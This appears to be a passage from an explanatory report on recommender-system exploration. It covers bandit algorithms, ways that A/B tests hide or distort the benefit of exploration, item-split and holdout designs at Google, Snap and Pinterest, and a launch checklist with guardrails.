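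Exploration is worthwhile only if the app can use what it learns. Suppose a new item has a one-in-four chance of a 12% click rate and otherwise has 8%, while the established item has 10%. Showing the new item 500 times loses 5 clicks on average. If the trial always identifies the better item, it adds an average of 0.5 clicks for every 100 later showings. The app needs 1,000 later showings to break even, so the trial isn't worth running in a campaign of 1,200 total showings.

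Zhou, Li and Wang (2026), in *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits*, make this argument precise. They study rules that always show the item with the highest value of

(clicks + α) / (showings + β)

With α and β at zero, this is the plain greedy rule. With larger values, every item starts with an optimistic estimate, so the app abandons an item only after more bad results. For a given β/α, plain greedy gives the lowest upper bound on lost clicks in campaigns shorter than a certain length. In longer campaigns, some optimism reduces that bound.

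They compared their rules with 13 others in simulations with two or five options and 600 to 1,600 trials per option. A version given the campaign's length, but not the options' success rates, lost 13.5% fewer successes on average than the best of the others. Success rates in the simulations were often far above ordinary click rates, and each trial would provide less information at lower rates. The results support exploring less in short campaigns, but the winning rule still explored more than a plain greedy rule.

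### Learning clicks faster

A bandit can only learn about the reward it receives. In LinUCB's test at Yahoo, the reward was a click. Suppose 10% of the people shown one video click on it, and 80% of those who click are glad they watched. Another video has a misleading title, and 15% click on it, but only 40% of them are glad. The first video satisfies 8 of every 100 people shown it, and the second satisfies 6. A bandit rewarded for clicks will settle on the second video, and a better exploration method will make it do so sooner.

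Better rewards reduce the problem. Roblox counted a play session only if it passed a minimum length, which excludes people who leave at once because a thumbnail misled them. But players can still regret a long session. Survey answers come closer to preference, but few users give them, as Kuaishou's response rate showed. A bandit could instead use satisfaction predicted from behaviour, provided the team keeps checking those predictions against new survey answers.

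### Matching the method to the case

When a user is new, each click has to inform the app's estimates for many items. The quiz app's bandit did this by starting from the results of earlier users. Zhu and colleagues built a system that chooses an aspect, such as genre, before it chooses a film. They spread each result across the selected tags according to how relevant each tag is to the film. If a film is strongly tagged as a dark comedy and weakly as a heist film, the viewer's response changes the estimate for dark comedies more than the estimate for heist films.

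When a user's tastes change quickly within a session, old evidence should lose weight. Russo and colleagues do this in Thompson sampling by moving each item's parameters part of the way back towards the prior at every step. If the parameters move 10% of the way each time, a click from ten steps ago has about 35% of its original weight. The distributions never become very narrow, so the app never stops exploring. This works only if tastes stay stable for long enough to find a good option, and a visit with 15 clicks may end before that. Showing items for several purposes on one page, or asking the user a question, will usually be quicker.

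| | New user | New item | Volatile session |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is uncertain | What this person likes | Who will like this item | What this visit is for |
| Method to try first | Thompson sampling over types of item | Thompson sampling with a chosen starting chance, or an uncertainty bonus in a very large catalogue | A page that covers the likely purposes, then a question |
| Starting estimate | Results from earlier users | The item's content and the current best item's click rate | This session's clicks, with older ones fading |
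| Limit on the risk | Some familiar items on every screen | A relevance floor and a cap on showings between updates | No immediate change to the long-term profile |
| When to skip exploration | Most people leave after one screen | The item will expire before a trial can pay off | One purpose is much likelier than the rest |

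## Measuring whether exploration pays

Exploration reduces clicks immediately, and its benefit comes later, once the app has found good items it would otherwise have missed. An ordinary A/B test measures the initial loss well but can miss most of the benefit.

### How a test can hide the benefit

Suppose an app gets 100 clicks per 1,000 visits without exploration. Exploring costs 1 click per 1,000 visits among the people who see the uncertain items. The good items it finds add 3 clicks per 1,000 visits if all users take part, or 1.5 if half do. Once the app knows that an item is good, it recommends it to everyone, including the control group:

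| | Cost of exploring | Gain from items found | Clicks per 1,000 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exploration | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Test, exploring half | −1 | +1.5 | 100.5 |
| Test, control half | 0 | +1.5 | 101.5 |
| Exploration for everyone | −1 | +3 | 102 |

The test shows a loss of 1 click, although a full launch would gain 2. Adding more users wouldn't correct this, because the control group would still benefit from the discoveries without exploring.

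The treatment and control groups in an A/B test usually share training data as well as items. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) examines a test that promoted recently published content in some countries. Among the other countries, those whose earlier viewing overlapped most with that of the treated countries engaged more with recent content during the test. This pattern would appear if the treatment affected recommendations elsewhere through shared data, but the degree of overlap wasn't random, so other differences between countries could also explain it.

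Data leakage between two rules under test can make the worse one look better. In *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, Li, Wang and Wang (2025) prove that a greedy rule's expected losses, which keep growing when it runs alone, stay bounded when it shares data with a standard exploring rule. The exploring rule still incurs losses from its trials, so the greedy rule looks better. When the worse rule is worse because it explores too much, the better rule still looks better on average.

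One suggested check is to change the size of the groups. In the example, the control version looks better, but cutting the exploring group from 50% of users to 10% would shrink the gain from discoveries to 0.3 clicks and lower the average across all users from 101 to 100.2. If overall results get worse as the apparent winner gets more traffic, the test has probably picked the wrong version. A seasonal drop in demand could produce the same pattern, so the group sizes need to change more than once.

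Tests can also be too short to capture the full effect of a change. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, report on a workshop with experts from 15 platforms, where tests typically last three days to three months. On social media, a change in ranking takes about a month to reach half its eventual effect on the number of daily users. If the remaining effect halves every month, a two-week test captures 28% of the total and a three-month test 88%.

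The workshop's participants thought effects rarely change sign over time. In 95% of 200 tests at Netflix, the launch decision would have been the same after two weeks as after two months. But if both groups share the benefit of exploration, a longer test won't show it either.

### Dividing the items as well as the users

*Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a design that Google was using by 2023 to prevent leakage between groups. Each group gets the same fraction of users and items, such as 5% of each, and its users see only its items. All of a creator's items go to the same group. The fractions have to match because 5% of users exploring the whole catalogue would hardly change it.

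The main measure is the discoverable corpus, which counts items that succeed after exploration has stopped helping them:

discoverable corpus @X, Y = number of items that get more than X positive interactions within time Y after exploration

Suppose a video leaves exploration after 50 positive interactions and gets 130 more in the next week. It counts towards the seven-day measure for X = 100 but not for X = 1,000. A system can't raise the measure just by giving items more exposure during exploration.

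The live test reserved slots for new and little-known videos in the exploring group. Over seven days, that group's discoverable corpus was 119.4% larger than the control group's at a threshold of 100 interactions and 58.5% larger at 1,000. Over three months, it was about 50% larger at thresholds from 10,000 to 10 million interactions, so some of the videos found through exploration had become hits. The seven-day gap widened during the test, which Su and colleagues attribute to creators in the exploring group producing more successful videos.

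*Fresh Content Needs More Attention* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) reports the short-term effects of reserving one slot in a month-long test of the same design. Total viewing time fell by 0.12%, but positive interactions with new content rose by 2.52%, viewing time for small creators rose by 5.5%, and creators uploaded more as the month went on. Exploration was therefore worthwhile on Google's platform at the time, but a recommender that already predicts new items well may have less to gain from it.

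To test how the size of the catalogue affects users, Su and colleagues hid a random share of it from each person for four weeks. They counted the daily users who had interactions that were satisfying, as predicted by a model of survey answers. The count fell, and the loss grew over time. This is weaker evidence than the growth in the corpus, because losing random items, including old favourites, isn't the exact reverse of gaining newly discovered ones. Su and colleagues also note that the benefit of a larger corpus may level off.

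### What a smaller catalogue costs

Dividing the items leaves everyone in the test with less to choose from. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this effect at Snap in *The Price of Isolation* by running the same recommender in every group. Two groups each had 10% of viewers, but one could see new content from 70% of creators and the other from only 10%. The second group spent 12.3% less time on new content and completed 19.0% fewer new videos. In a group with 2% of viewers and 2% of creators, the losses were 29.8% and 41.8%. Losses across the whole feed were roughly a tenth as large.

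A recommender shows people its best matches, and the best of 100 candidates is usually worse than the best of 700. Shen and colleagues' model estimates the loss from keeping a fraction p of the catalogue as

loss = 1 − p^(1/α)

where α depends on how much better the rare excellent matches are than the rest. They estimate α at 14.9 for viewing time. Limiting the loss to 5% would then take 0.95^14.9, or 47%, of all creators and viewers in each group, so a company could run only one such test at a time. The formula is a rough guide, since it predicted a 21.3% loss of viewing time for the smallest group instead of 29.8%.

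Much of the loss cancels out when both groups have equally small catalogues, but the test still measures exploration in a poorer catalogue than users would have after launch. Brennan and colleagues point out that the loss doesn't cancel if one algorithm depends more than the other on a large catalogue or plenty of training data.

### Pinterest's fresh-content holdout

Gudmundsson and colleagues considered Google's design for Pinterest and rejected it for three reasons. First, Pinterest would have had to divide many separate collections of images, videos and products consistently across its home feed, Search and Related Pins, which would have taken too many resources. Second, a test on a fraction of the catalogue couldn't accurately measure how users respond to the full one. Third, smaller catalogues would harm users and limit how many tests could run at once.

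Pinterest instead runs a long-term holdout: one group of users sees only Pins created before the experiment began, while the other sees new Pins but loses an equal number of Pins at random. If the catalogue starts with 1,000 Pins and gains 100, the first group can see the original 1,000, and the second can see 1,000 of the 1,100. Both catalogues are the same size, so a difference in engagement reflects what the new Pins add. The holdout group can't benefit from discoveries made in the other group, because it never sees new Pins.

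| Measure | Change | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in successful sessions from new content, North America | +24% | 2025 gain against 2024 gain |
| The same gain, other countries | +49% | 2025 gain against 2024 gain |
| New Pins that reached an engagement threshold within 28 days | +41% | 2025 against 2024 |
| Providers with more than a set share of engagement | +99% | 2025 against 2024 |
| Engagement with under-explored Pins | +37% home feed, +13% Search, +27% Related Pins | Users with and without the changes made since mid-2024 |

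The 24% and 49% in the first two rows are the growth in the gap between the two groups from one year to the next, not the growth in total sessions. Gudmundsson and colleagues report a 2025 gain in shopping sessions of 18.5%, or 5.3 times the gain in other sessions in North America. If both numbers refer to that region, new content raised other sessions by about 3.5%. Growth of 24% would mean that this gain was about 2.8% a year earlier and rose by about 0.7 percentage points.

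The holdout measures the value of all new content, including Pins that would have succeeded without exploration. Better uploads could therefore have contributed to the growth in the gain. The rows for successful Pins and providers have no control group, so a rise in the number of uploads could explain part of those results.

### Measures that move within weeks

A holdout is too slow for testing every change, so Pinterest uses two faster measures. The first is graduation, the number of new Pins that collect a set number of positive engagements within a set number of days. Pinterest set the threshold at the point where a Pin's engagement rate becomes much less variable.

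Graduation still can't be used to compare two groups of users, because both contribute to the same Pin's total. For ordinary A/B tests, Pinterest counts positive engagements with Pins that are still under-explored, since each engagement comes from one user and so belongs to one group. In the clicks example, this measure would record the exploring group's trials as progress, even though those trials lowered the usual click count.

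Some leakage remains because a Pin that gains traction in one group may get more exposure in the other, which would make the improvement look too small. Gudmundsson and colleagues consider the effect minimal, partly because a Pin that graduates leaves the measure the next day, but they don't publish an estimate.

Engagement must also continue to predict graduation, and graduation to predict extra sessions. Sigerson and colleagues warn that a short-term measure can stop predicting the long-term result once teams start to optimise it. For example, if people who are active on day seven tend to stay, sending everyone a notification that day will raise activity without the same gain in retention. Pinterest can detect when a measure stops predicting the long-term result because the holdout keeps running.

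### What each design can establish

| Design | Users | Items | Creators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide users only | Immediate cost, with the full catalogue | Early engagement, but not later success | Very little, since both groups see their work |
| Divide users and items | Effects within a smaller catalogue | Later success without leakage | Changes in uploads and audience |
| Divide users and their training data | Value of what the model learns from exploring | Very little | Very little |
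| Hold out new items | Lasting value of new content | Value of new items as a whole | Very little |

Google used the third design to isolate one benefit of exploration. It trained one model on data from exploring users and another on data from the other users, then served both without exploration. Satisfaction was higher with the first model, and its advantage grew over three months.

A test of how exploration affects creators should track both the reactions they receive and whether they keep posting. In *Creator-Side Recommender System*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) find that likes and comments on the video app Kwai encourage creators to post again, whereas creators can't see how long people watched. Dividing the audience for a test can itself discourage creators. At Snap, creators who could reach 10% of viewers submitted 2.4% less than those who could reach 70%.

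### Whether people are better off

Even a perfect measure of return visits would not settle this question. In the two-selves model, User B's visits were worth one-sixteenth as much as User A's, but both kept opening the app. Short-term engagement can also fail to predict long-term engagement. Sigerson and colleagues describe how Facebook weakened its penalties for clickbait and other low-quality content for a group of users, who were more active after a month but less active after two years.

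A change in time spent also has no fixed meaning. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), feeds re-ranked to reduce polarisation lowered active time on Facebook and Reddit but raised it on X.

A better test would add surveys to a holdout and compare three randomly chosen groups for at least six months:

- Group A gets the normal service, including exploration.
- Group B gets no exploratory recommendations but can see new items once they have graduated.
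- Group C sees no items created after the test began.

Groups A and B would each lose random items so that all three catalogues stay the same size. The difference between A and B would measure what people lose by exploring, and the difference between B and C would measure the value of the successful new items. The second difference is likely to overstate the benefit of exploration, because some of those items would have succeeded without it.

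The survey should ask about randomly chosen recommendations, both at the time and the next day. It should also reach people who have stopped opening the app. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 52% satisfied, the survey needs about 9,800 answers per group. At Kuaishou's rate of one answer per 10,000 views, that would take about 98 million views per group, so most services would have to ask more often.

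The results should be broken down by how new and how active users are, and by whether their tastes are common, using only data from before the test. Short tests overrepresent heavy users because occasional visitors may not appear in them. Wang and colleagues found that their system for the least-known videos got about the same rate of worthwhile clicks from casual users as a faster-learning alternative, but a much lower rate from regular users. Detecting the same difference within each category of user requires 9,800 answers from that category in each test group.

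### A launch checklist

The numerical limits below are examples, and each service should set its own.

1. Before the test, run the same system in both groups to confirm that they match. If the design divides items, also measure what the smaller catalogue costs.
2. Choose one main measure of benefit and a few guardrails, which are measures that must not get much worse. Reasonable guardrails are a loss of 0.3% in total viewing time and 2 percentage points in satisfaction, overall and in each main user group.
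3. Pass a guardrail only if the confidence interval rules out a loss beyond its limit. For viewing time, an interval from −0.20% to −0.04% passes. An interval from −0.50% to +0.26% fails, even though it includes zero.
4. Also require that no measure shows a significant deterioration. In simulations with 100 analyses per test, *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) found that this extra condition lowered the chance of approving a harmless change only from 80.1% to 79.3%.
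5. Fix the duration in advance. Four weeks may be enough to measure the immediate cost and engagement with under-explored items, but return visits need at least three months. A news service can't withhold new items for that long, so it should divide users and items instead.
6. Stop early for harm if the whole confidence interval lies beyond a guardrail's limit, using intervals designed for repeated checks. With five user groups and an ordinary 5% test for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 23%, so adjust for the number of groups as well.
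7. Don't stop early because clicks have risen or because no benefit has appeared yet.
8. If the guardrails hold, expand in steps, for example to 10%, 50% and then nearly all users, and check at each step whether overall results move as the test predicted.
9. Keep a small holdout after launch and set a date for reviewing it. If new items haven't improved return visits or satisfaction by then, reduce exploration to the level needed to keep learning about new items.
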